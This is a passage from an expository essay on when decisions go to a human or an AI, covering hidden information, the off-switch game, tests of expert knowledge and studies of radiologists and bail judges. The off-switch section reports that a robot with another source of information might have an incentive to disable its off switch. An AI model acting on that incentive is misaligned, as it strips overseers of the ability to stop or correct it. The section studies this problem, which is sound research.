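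Their main theorem is that the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of possible facts grows. It applies to someone who does not know in advance what role any non-standard fact plays. It also assumes that the extra facts complicate the relation between facts and outcome without changing how unpredictable the outcome is.

Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe a patient and the doctor learns two of them. Her evaluation is an average over the 262,144 possible patients who share those two answers. Because each average covers so many possibilities, it hardly differs whichever two facts she learns. As the number of facts grows, she also has more sets to choose from, which helps, but the averages converge fast enough to outweigh this.

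A patient who wants an accurate evaluation should therefore generally choose the algorithm. Iakovlev and Liang find that if the human sees 10 per cent of the facts and the algorithm 90 per cent, 14 facts are enough for this conclusion, under a fairly weak condition on the patient's preferences. This holds even though they assume that the human reasons perfectly and learns whichever facts help the patient most.

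The result fails when somebody knows which facts matter. A patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 knows that this raises his risk of a thyroid condition, so telling the doctor is valuable. The physician with the bruised patient similarly knows what bruises mean for someone who may need a blood thinner. The result can also fail when the relevant facts are few enough to cover in one conversation. Iakovlev and Liang also leave out information that the algorithm cannot get at all, such as facts that privacy rules keep from it.

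So although the theorem does not show that V is small in any particular clinic, it weakens the general argument that a human must be better because she sees the whole person. That belief is common, and Iakovlev and Liang cite research in which it was a significant reason patients resisted medical AI. A hospital that relies on V should be able to name at least some of the hidden facts that would change a treatment.

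### The off-switch game

Sometimes the hidden information is the human's own preferences. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this case with a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth *u* to the human, where *u* may be negative. The human knows *u*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to maximise value for the human, so higher numbers are better here.

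Without her, the most the robot can expect is max(E[u], 0), the larger of the expected value of *u* and 0. If it waits and she makes no mistakes, she allows the action only when *u* is positive, which is worth E[max(u, 0)]. This is never lower than max(E[u], 0), by the earlier proof with the signs reversed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that information never has a negative expected value.

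For example, suppose that *u* is 4 with probability 3/4 and −4 with probability 1/4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 3, because she blocks the action when it would do harm, so her information is worth 1. If the robot already knew whether *u* was positive or negative, her information would be worth 0 and the robot would have no reason to wait.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, her shortfall is 4*e* and waiting for her is worth 3 − 4*e*. The robot should then wait only if *e* is below 1/4.

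Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which she errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *u* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ² · E[g′(u)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here g(u) is the probability that she allows an action worth *u*, and g′(u) is how steeply this probability rises with *u*. A correction is a choice that differs from what the robot would have done alone. The last term is the loss her corrections would cause if they were unrelated to *u*, and the term before it is the benefit from their connection to *u*. Waiting is therefore better when the robot is uncertain about *u* and her choices follow *u* closely. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement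 is poor.

Making the robot less certain is not a general solution. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain about what the human wants has a strong incentive to wait but is too inefficient to be useful.

The game also assumes that the human's choice is the only source of information about *u*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were another source, the robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn about *u* that way and then decide for itself. A physician's advantage has the same weakness, because someone may find a way to record U.

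*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) allows both the human and the AI to have private information. In one of its examples, a woman wants to delete files with the help of an AI assistant. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code for deleting the files was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

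| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her, she should block the code on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant always decides alone, it can get at most 0.5. The best plan, worth 1.75, is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and wait for her when the code is modern.

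The routing rule leads to the same plan. With legacy code, running it is worth 1 on average, while her choices are worth −0.5. With modern code, the assistant can get only 0, while her choices are worth 2.5. With legacy code, she loses more from not seeing which type of code it is than she gains from what she knows.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other side knows, it can make all the decisions without any loss. A physician who has read the record and examined the patient could do this if she made no mistakes and her time cost nothing.

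A better-informed human should sometimes get fewer of the decisions. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the woman at first sees only the first digit of the version number. Letting her see the whole number raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, yet the assistant waits for her less often. The two of them can now avoid the one disastrous combination and run the code in all the others, but only if the assistant runs one type of code without asking.

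Garber and colleagues also prove that more information never lowers the best payoff the human and the assistant can reach together. But it can lower the payoff they actually get if the human ignores what she could infer from the assistant's waiting. Good's theorem likewise covers only people who make the best use of what they learn.

### Whether humans are irreplaceable

Gao and Yin write that humans "may be irreplaceable" even if the AI policy is optimal. This is true for a given record when the human shortfall plus the handling cost is below V. A human who has the hidden information can still fail this condition, as the human with q = 0.6 did, because her shortfall of 0.6 is larger than the V of 0.5.

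The claim also depends on U staying unrecorded. Suppose a nurse can record U at a cost of K per instance. An AI policy that used U perfectly would have a total risk of r⁺(x) + K, while the human's total is r⁺(x) plus the human's shortfall and the handling cost C. Recording U is then better whenever K is below the shortfall plus C. For a human with q = 0.8 and C = 0.1, that is any K below 0.4. Someone still has to look at the patient, but that person need not be qualified to choose the treatment.

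Such a change would take time because old records have no column for bruises. The designers would have to collect new cases and wait for the outcomes before the AI could use information about bruises well. Until then, the AI shortfall could be large enough to keep the physician ahead. Her advantage lasts longer where the important facts differ from patient to patient and nobody could have listed them in advance, provided she notices them and knows what to do about them.

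## Testing whether experts know something the data do not

A hospital can test whether its physicians use information missing from its records by comparing patients whose records match. Suppose physicians admitted one patient in each of many matched pairs and sent the other home. If the admitted patients came to harm more often than those sent home, by more than chance would explain, and admission itself did not cause the difference, the physicians must have known something that was not in the records.

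To state this exactly, let Y be 1 if a patient comes to harm and 0 otherwise, and let Ŷ be the physician's judgement about whether that will happen. The claim to disprove is

H₀: Y is independent of Ŷ, given X

If H₀ is true, someone who already has the record learns nothing about the outcome from the physician's judgement. H₀ is true when the hidden information is irrelevant to the outcome, or when it is relevant but the physician fails to notice it.

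### The swap test

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test of H₀ that needs no model of how the expert thinks. It has four steps:

1. Find L pairs of past instances with recorded features as close as possible, using each instance only once.
2. Compute the human's loss on the real data, such as the share of wrong judgements.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, exchange the two judgements but leave the features and outcomes where they are. Then compute the loss again.
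4. Repeat the third step K times, and count how often the swapped data have a lower loss than the real data, tossing a coin to settle ties.

The p-value is the share of swapped datasets that rank above the real one, apart from a small correction of 1/(K + 1). If two patients have identical records and H₀ is true, whatever led the physician to admit only one of them was unrelated to their outcomes, so the opposite assignment was equally likely. The real dataset is therefore another random draw of the same kind as the swapped ones, with about a 5 per cent chance of ranking among the best 5 per cent.

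When judgements and outcomes are both yes or no, most pairs don't affect the test. A swap changes the number of errors only if the physician judged the two patients differently and their outcomes also differed. The physician then got either both patients right or both wrong. Under H₀ these are equally likely, so the number of such pairs the physician got right is distributed like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. The result doesn't depend on how much worse a missed bleed is than a needless admission, because each swap that matters adds or removes one error of each kind.

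Real records seldom match exactly, so the test pairs similar ones and assumes that the expert treats them similarly. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 instances with three continuous features and an expert who had no hidden information. When they paired all 500, the test wrongly detected hidden information every time.

Using only the closest pairs reduces this problem but makes real expertise harder to detect. In another simulation, the recorded features were useless, so the expert could beat chance only by using hidden information. With 1,200 instances, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an expert who was right about 60 per cent of the time. With 200 instances, the expert had to be right about 75 per cent of the time for the same chance of detection. A negative result from a small hospital is therefore weak evidence that its physicians know nothing beyond the recorded features.

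### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The recorded features were the nine inputs to a standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and liver disease. They treated a decision to admit as a prediction of harm. Harm meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. They generated 1,000 swapped datasets for each number of pairs.

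| Pairs | Swaps that would add errors | Swaps that would remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

With 100 pairs, only six were informative, and the physicians were right in five. Six fair coin tosses give five or more heads about 6 per cent of the time, counting exactly five as half, which agrees with the p-value. With 1,000 pairs, all still exact matches, the physicians were right in 42 of the 44 informative pairs. They may have known, for example, whether the patient was taking a blood thinner, which is not an input to the score.

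However, "hidden" here only means absent from the nine inputs. The score sorts haemoglobin and blood pressure into bands, so two patients with identical inputs can have different exact measurements. A physician can see those measurements, but a better algorithm could use them too. Alur and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the exact measurements. The p-value was again below 0.001 with 500 or more pairs, although none of the pairs now matched exactly. X still excluded the medication list and the nurses' notes. An algorithm given the whole file might capture much of what these physicians knew. Checking this would require a new test with the whole file as X.

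The test also assumes that the judgement does not affect the outcome, which is doubtful for hospital admission. If a patient with a borderline bleed is admitted, a specialist may operate, and the operation counts as harm. At home, the same bleed might have stopped by itself and not been counted. Admission and harm would then be correlated even if the physicians knew nothing beyond X. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is much reduced here, because they can see which discharged patients came back and because a different doctor decides on the procedure. That helps, but the specialist can only treat patients who are in the hospital. The problem is worse for decisions such as prescribing a blood thinner, which is meant to change the outcome.

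### Why passing the test is not enough

The same physicians who passed the test made the right decision only 55 per cent of the time, because they admitted 86 per cent of patients although only about 42 per cent came to harm. A rule that admits everyone with a score above 1 was right 60 per cent of the time, and one with a threshold of 7 was right 79 per cent.

Accuracy is an unfair measure here, because physicians accept many needless admissions to avoid sending home someone who is bleeding. They admitted 99 per cent of the patients who came to harm, while the rule with a threshold of 7 admitted 73 per cent. The rule with a threshold of 1 admitted 98 per cent, with fewer needless admissions than the physicians. On these rounded figures, the physicians have a lower risk than that rule only if a missed case is at least about twelve times as bad as a needless admission, before counting their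 time. The swap test can't show which has the lower risk, because its result doesn't depend on how much worse a missed case is.

In a simulation by Alur and colleagues, an expert predicts less accurately than an algorithm despite having information the algorithm lacks. The outcome is X + U plus random noise. The algorithm sees only X and predicts X. The expert sees both X and U but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and her predictions include some noise. Her mean squared error is 2.67, against 1.33 for the algorithm. Even after the best possible rescaling of her predictions, it is 1.92. The test still detects her hidden information in 94 per cent of simulated datasets.

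In the one-record example, a human who picks the right action with probability 0.6 would also pass the test, given enough cases, because her choices depend on U. The router should still leave every instance with the AI. Passing doesn't even show that the hidden information has positive value, because knowledge that improves a forecast may not change the best action.

### Groups that no available model can tell apart

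Matched pairs run out when the features are rich. No two chest X-rays are identical, for example. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical records with groups of instances that look alike to every model someone could realistically use. A group S is *indistinguishable* if every model f in the chosen class satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

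for some small number α. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Inside such a group, no model's predictions follow the outcome closely. If the human's judgements do, they add something that none of the models provides.

To bound the gain, suppose that the outcome Y and the human's judgement Ŷ both lie between 0 and 1. Within a group, the best constant guess has a mean squared error equal to the variance of Y. No model in the class can improve on that guess by more than 2α, because its predictions hardly vary with Y. The best straight-line formula for predicting Y from Ŷ improves on the constant guess by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ). This is at least 4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)², because the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. The formula therefore beats every model in the class if 4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)² is larger than 2α. This guarantee applies to a formula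 that uses the human's judgement as an input, and letting the human make the decision alone can still give worse results.

Alur and colleagues tried the method on 500 chest X-rays and the diagnosis of atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. They took the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct diagnosis and compared three other radiologists with eight leading models from a public competition. Over all 500 images, the three radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But in one group of 148 images, nearly 30 per cent of the total, all eight models diagnosed atelectasis in every image. The models therefore cleared none of the patients without atelectasis in that group, while the three radiologists correctly cleared 43, 48 and 19 per cent of them.

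The radiologists also missed some collapsed lungs that the models caught. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse and 42 did not. The models diagnosed a collapse in every patient, so they made 42 errors, while the radiologists made 41, 51 and 41. The radiologists did better on the measure that Alur and colleagues use, the correlation between diagnosis and truth, because anyone who always gives the same answer scores zero on it. Sending these patients to a radiologist would gain almost nothing if all errors count equally, and it would do harm if a missed collapse is worse than a false alarm.

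This experiment also provides no evidence of hidden information, because the radiologists, like the models, saw only the X-ray. Anything the radiologists added came from the image, so a better model could learn to find it. In the four-term rule, their contribution belongs to the AI shortfall, which newer models may already have reduced.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the same bleeding patients. Grouping 2,893 of them by identical values on nine coarse inputs had produced 669 sets, most with only a few members. The new method used only seven groups, which no decision tree of up to three levels could divide much further. Within these groups, the physicians' decisions still correlated with outcomes. Adding those decisions to the prediction lowered the mean squared error on the remaining 724 patients from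 0.144 to 0.136, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The seven groups can also be used for simple routing. For each group, a plan admits everyone, discharges everyone or leaves the decisions to the physicians. One plan left a single group to the physicians and automated 86 per cent of decisions. It admitted 54 per cent of the patients who came to no harm, compared with 77 per cent under the physicians alone. It also admitted 97.4 per cent of those who did come to harm, but Alur and colleagues warn that this falls short of the 99 per cent that clinical guidelines expect. They chose the plan after scoring all 2,187 possible plans on the same 724 patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

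### Experiments that change what people see

An experimenter can also give people a piece of information in some cases, withhold it in others and compare the results. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history, which the AI did not have, contained the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that there were 324 X-rays.

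Radiologists are expensive to recruit, so each one worked under all four experimental conditions. In one version of the experiment, they never saw the same patient twice. In another, they assessed each patient under every condition, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget their earlier answer. In a third, they assessed each patient first without the AI and then with it. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the medical conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

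Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. The radiologists moved towards the AI's answer, but not far enough, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same image. The AI's predictions improved their diagnoses when those predictions were confident and worsened them when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

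This is better evidence of useful hidden information than the swap test provides, because the researchers controlled who had the information. But the improvement from the history doesn't measure how much the hidden information would add to a system with a good AI. A note from the treating doctor may only prompt a radiologist to look again at part of the image that a strong model would not have missed.

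The age of the AI also matters. Agarwal and colleagues first released the paper in July 2023, and its algorithm, which dates from 2019, accepted only images. The history was missing for practical and privacy reasons, but a hospital could give a newer model the reasons for referral, vital signs and laboratory results. The finding that radiologists benefit from the history would then no longer be a reason to route cases to them.

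Alur and colleagues also used data from an experiment in which people looked at photographs of teams that had tried to get out of an escape room and guessed which teams had succeeded. The models got only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best model was right 72 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the best set of human guessers. But within every group of photographs that the models could not divide further, the human guesses still carried extra information. A model that takes the photograph itself as input might also pick up that information.

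In a study of house prices by Hemmer and colleagues, participants could see photographs of the houses that were not available to the model. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026), their 2024 paper identifies differences in information and capability as two sources of a team's advantage over its members. The photographs create a difference in information.

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes a house-price experiment without photographs. Participants priced 24 houses from a table of facts and a model's prediction, and learned the true price after each of the first 12. As "unobservables", the facts withheld from the model, the researchers chose the features that individually best predicted price. Unlike a physician's bedside impressions, these features are recorded, so a researcher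 can train one model with them and one without them to estimate how much they improve predictions, and then test how much of that improvement people achieve.

### Overrides in the field

In ordinary work, people show that they think they know better than an AI by overriding it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed radiologists who used an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12 per cent. Some rejected half and others almost none, which suggests that overrides depend heavily on who is reading the scan.

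Sometimes the radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54 per cent of the follow-up scans within 30 days of such a diagnosis, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Override rates alone can't show whether the radiologists had information that the AI lacked.

A software fault in Pittsburgh's child-welfare system gave researchers a clearer test, because they could later work out which risk scores had been wrong. In August 2016, Allegheny County began showing its hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible abuse or neglect, to help them decide whether to investigate. The fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros, so the score staff saw sometimes differed from the one correct data would have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga,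 Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, between January 2015 and December 2017.

The staff used the score, since their decisions followed it more closely after the launch, but they did not follow it blindly. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports whose correct score was higher and around 30 per cent of the others. If a report was flagged as highest-risk, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They still investigated only 66 per cent of flagged reports, and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. Outside the top range, they were worse at noticing scores that were too high.

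This may have come from what the staff heard on the telephone, which never entered the model, but they could also open the county's records, which still held the correct values. If a worker saw a long history of earlier reports that the score had counted as zero, the worker was using recorded information that the model should have had. The benchmark has the same limitation, because the "correct" score is the model's own prediction from the right inputs. Agreement with it shows that the staff could make up for the fault, but not that they knew more than a working model would.

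The results of the investigations also don't settle whether staff had hidden information. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15 per cent of the others. So the extra investigations were worthwhile, but the correct score would have flagged many of the same families. Comparing reports with the same correct score would be closer to a test of hidden information, although we don't know whether social workers would have opened a case for the reports that staff did not investigate.

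In the four-term rule, the fault increased the AI shortfall, and repairing the software would remove that part of the staff's advantage. While the fault lasted, staff had to see every report to correct for it. A router that received the same zeros could have mistaken a high-risk family for a low-risk one and left the decision to the AI, and nobody would have opened the records and noticed the mistake.

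## When people have the information and still decide worse

A person can have hidden information and still decide badly, so the routing rule includes the human shortfall. The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) is the source of the broken-leg example, in which a single unrecorded fact rightly overturns a good statistical prediction.

The usual reply is that people see broken legs too often, and Meehl came to agree. In 1989 he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded from research on clinical judgement that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions to it.

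People with extra information can still decide worse than a formula if they wrongly override even a small share of its correct predictions. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. In 40 of the 100 wrong ones, a person could see a fact that reverses the prediction. If she catches all 40 but also overrides 5 per cent of the 900 correct predictions, she removes 40 errors and adds 45. The hidden information could prevent 0.04 errors per case, but her shortfall is 0.045, so the formula should keep the cases even if her handling cost is zero. If she wrongly overrides only 2 per cent of the correct predictions, she adds 18 errors and is worth consulting at any handling cost below 0.022 errors per case. A more accurate formula gives her more correct predictions to override by mistake, so she has to be more selective.

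Much of the evidence on how well real experts decide comes from bail courts. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Each judge makes many of these decisions, often for a narrow purpose set by law. Courts also tend to assign cases to judges almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants.

### Outcomes seen only for released defendants

The court will usually find out if a released defendant misses a court date or commits a crime, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. This makes it hard to test an algorithm that would have released some of the people judges jailed. An analyst could assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. But if judges jailed them for good reasons that are not in the record, they are more dangerous than those released defendants, and the algorithm will look better than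 it is.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this by using differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm starts with the 90 whom the lenient judge released and jails the ten with the highest predicted risk. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known, so we can compare them with those of the strict judge's 80. If the algorithm's 80 commit fewer crimes, it chose better than the strict judge did. The method cannot test releasing anyone whom the lenient judge jailed, because the outcome of that release is unknown.

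In one of their policy simulations, crime falls by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or the share jailed falls by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. The simulation re-ranks all defendants, including those whom judges jailed, so these figures depend more on assumptions about unseen outcomes than the comparison of lenient and strict judges does.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the judges' own release decisions from the recorded features, then let it decide whom to release. It did better than the judges. The model keeps the judges' consistent responses to the record and drops everything else that influenced them, including what they noticed in the courtroom, their mood and their tiredness. If those other influences had improved the decisions on balance, the model would have done worse than the judges. The judges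 may still have had useful information that wasn't in the record, but noise in their decisions outweighed any benefit from it.

### Judges who override a risk score

A result for a whole court could hide some judges who use hidden information well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for such judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city where bail judges receive an algorithm's risk scores and a recommendation. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended jail for the riskiest 16 per cent of defendants. Judges released 54 per cent of these defendants and jailed 12 per cent of those the algorithm recommended releasing.

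Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. A strict judge's released defendants should have a lower misconduct rate than a lenient judge's, even if the strict judge is no better at predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 75 per cent of defendants, the comparison is with the 75 per cent to whom the algorithm gives the lowest risk scores.

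The comparison requires the misconduct rate of everyone below a given score, including people some judges jailed. To estimate it, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate for defendants below that score against the misconduct rate of those released. They fitted a straight line through the 62 points and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100 per cent. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far beyond the data.

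An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent did worse than they would have by choosing the same number of defendants at random.

The comparison with random choice is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, is 14 points for the 69 per cent figure and 6 points for the 90 per cent figure. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. The fitted line implies that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released. These figures imply that about 9 per cent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, so the judges jailed people who were safer than those they released.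 But the 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of 1 point, and because the jailed group is small, its rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 20 per cent, which means the jailed defendants could have been somewhat riskier than the released ones.

The comparison with the algorithm depends less on the fitted line. In a version that extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed any outcome for the remaining defendants, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Differences between judges also persisted. When the first half of a judge's cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 percentage point above the algorithm's, her rate in the second half was on average 0.69 points above it.

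#### What sets the better judges apart

To study the differences between judges, Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as low-skill if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was at least 90 per cent, and as high-skill otherwise. Some high-skill judges are therefore probably worse than the algorithm too, so the two groups should differ less than truly good and bad judges do.

Low-skill and high-skill judges overrode the algorithm equally often and responded to the recorded features in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues then modeled each group's decisions separately. The low-skill judges did worse than their model, as the New York judges had. The high-skill judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they added useful information. Relative to the algorithm, low-skill judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points. Their predictable use of the recorded features accounts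 for only 0.7 points, so most of the increase came from decisions that departed from their usual pattern.

Some of these departures involved facts that the judges could see but the algorithm did not use. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicts misconduct well. Low-skill judges were also more willing to release people with warning signs that predict misconduct, such as an official's note that the defendant might be a threat to others. In a survey, low-skill judges gave more weight to demographics such as race, while high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

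Low-skill judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, although the arrest gave them almost no information about the defendants they were now seeing. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed.

Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Only a career in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

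Two features of this court limit what a designer can conclude from it. First, the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was a video call of under five minutes. Most of the "private information" was therefore on paper, where a better algorithm could have used it. Second, the high-skill judges did more than predict. They were 9 points more likely to require conditions such as drug or alcohol treatment, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If those conditions prevented misconduct, part of the judges' advantage came from choosing better actions for the same people. Counting every decision as "release" or "jail" makes that part look like better prediction.

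### A mistake or a different goal

An apparent mistake may be a sensible decision by someone with another goal. A judge who releases a risky defendant may want to keep a mother with her children, or may think the charge is too minor to justify weeks in jail. If the outcome measure leaves out these reasons, the judge will look like a poor predictor. The same is true of a physician who withholds a blood thinner because the patient dreads a bleed more than a stroke.

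Holding the release rate fixed removes one such difference, since leniency no longer counts as an error. To address other goals, Angelova and colleagues rely partly on the law, which requires judges in that city to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and found that 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. But the more accurate judges tended to be fairer, so trading accuracy for fairness does not explain the results.

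Kleinberg and colleagues ran similar checks and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities. These checks can only rule out goals that someone thought of and could measure.

#### A test that allows for private information

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks which decisions can't be explained by any reasonable combination of goals and private information. Without further assumptions, any pattern of decisions could be optimal, either because a judge may care about every characteristic of a defendant for its own sake or because jailed defendants might have behaved in any way at all if released.

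A test is possible if some characteristics matter to the judge only because they help her predict. Suppose she may treat defendants of different races differently, but cares about earlier missed court dates only as a sign of future ones. She releases a defendant when she estimates that his chance of missing court is below some limit. Her estimates can use any hidden information, as long as they are accurate.

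Consider only defendants of one race, so that the limit is the same for all of them. Whatever their record, the people she releases must miss court at a rate no higher than the limit, and the people she jails would have missed court at a rate no lower than the limit. It follows that

failure rate of those released with record *x* ≤ limit ≤ failure rate of those jailed with record *x′*

for any two records *x* and *x′*. If the first rate is higher than the last, she has ranked the two groups wrongly, and neither strictness nor secret knowledge can excuse it.

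We can't observe how many jailed defendants would have missed court, but near-random assignment of cases to judges lets us estimate the maximum. Suppose a lenient judge releases 95 of 100 defendants with clean records, and 10 of them miss court. Even if the other five would all have missed court too, the total would be at most 15. A stricter judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 80, of whom 9 miss court. At most 6 of the 20 she jailed, or 30 per cent, would then have missed court. If 40 per cent of the defendants she released with long histories of missed dates also missed court, she fails the test because she released a higher-risk group while jailing a lower-risk one.

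Rambachan's 2022 draft uses data on New York City from 2008 to 2013 to estimate that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes of this kind. The true share could be higher, because a judge can make many mistakes without producing a contradiction that the test detects. The judges with detected mistakes reacted too little to the difference between defendants with low-risk and high-risk records, so their detectable errors were concentrated at the two ends of the risk range.

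The 90 per cent from the mid-Atlantic city and the 20 per cent measure different things. Angelova and colleagues estimate how many judges do worse than an algorithm at preventing misconduct, and assume that preventing it is what judges want. Rambachan counts only judges whose decisions make no sense under any of a wide range of goals. He also argues that Kleinberg and colleagues, by pooling all the judges, implicitly assumed that the judges had the same goals and private information. His own test avoids this by examining each judge separately, but it still needs the assumption about which characteristics matter only for prediction. If a judge jails people with long records because she thinks they deserve it, the test could misclassify her moral view as a bad forecast.

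#### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers have a related problem, because they never find out how the applicants they rejected would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced it at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Hires made with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer. The test gave each applicant a colour rating, and employees rated green, the top colour, stayed 11 per cent longer than those with moderate scores, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Testing vs. Discretion*.

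Managers could still pass over a green applicant for one with a lower score. If they did this because of something useful they noticed in the interview, managers who did it more often should have made better hires. Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicant pools, those who appeared to overrule the test more often had hires who left sooner. This is evidence against frequent overruling, but a manager who overrules the test twice a year may still have good reasons.

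Length of service is an incomplete measure of a good employee, and a manager might accept a shorter stay from someone who works harder. Hoffman and colleagues chose this measure because turnover is expensive in these jobs and training takes up much of a typical worker's stay. A manager may also prefer people he gets on with. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016) notes that managers may have poor judgement or preferences that conflict with the firm's interests. The firm loses either way, so it does not need to know which explanation is right to make its routing decision.

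#### Whose goal belongs in the loss

The hiring case suggests a general answer to the objection. If the organisation shares the person's goal, the loss function should include it, because leaving it out overstates the human shortfall. Harm from pursuing a goal the organisation rejects is part of the shortfall, however skilfully the person pursues it.

Most courts would reject the goal of avoiding blame. Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. This fits the idea that a judge has less to fear from a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. Judges who decide without a recommendation may therefore be stricter partly to protect themselves, and a court should count the resulting needless jailings against them.

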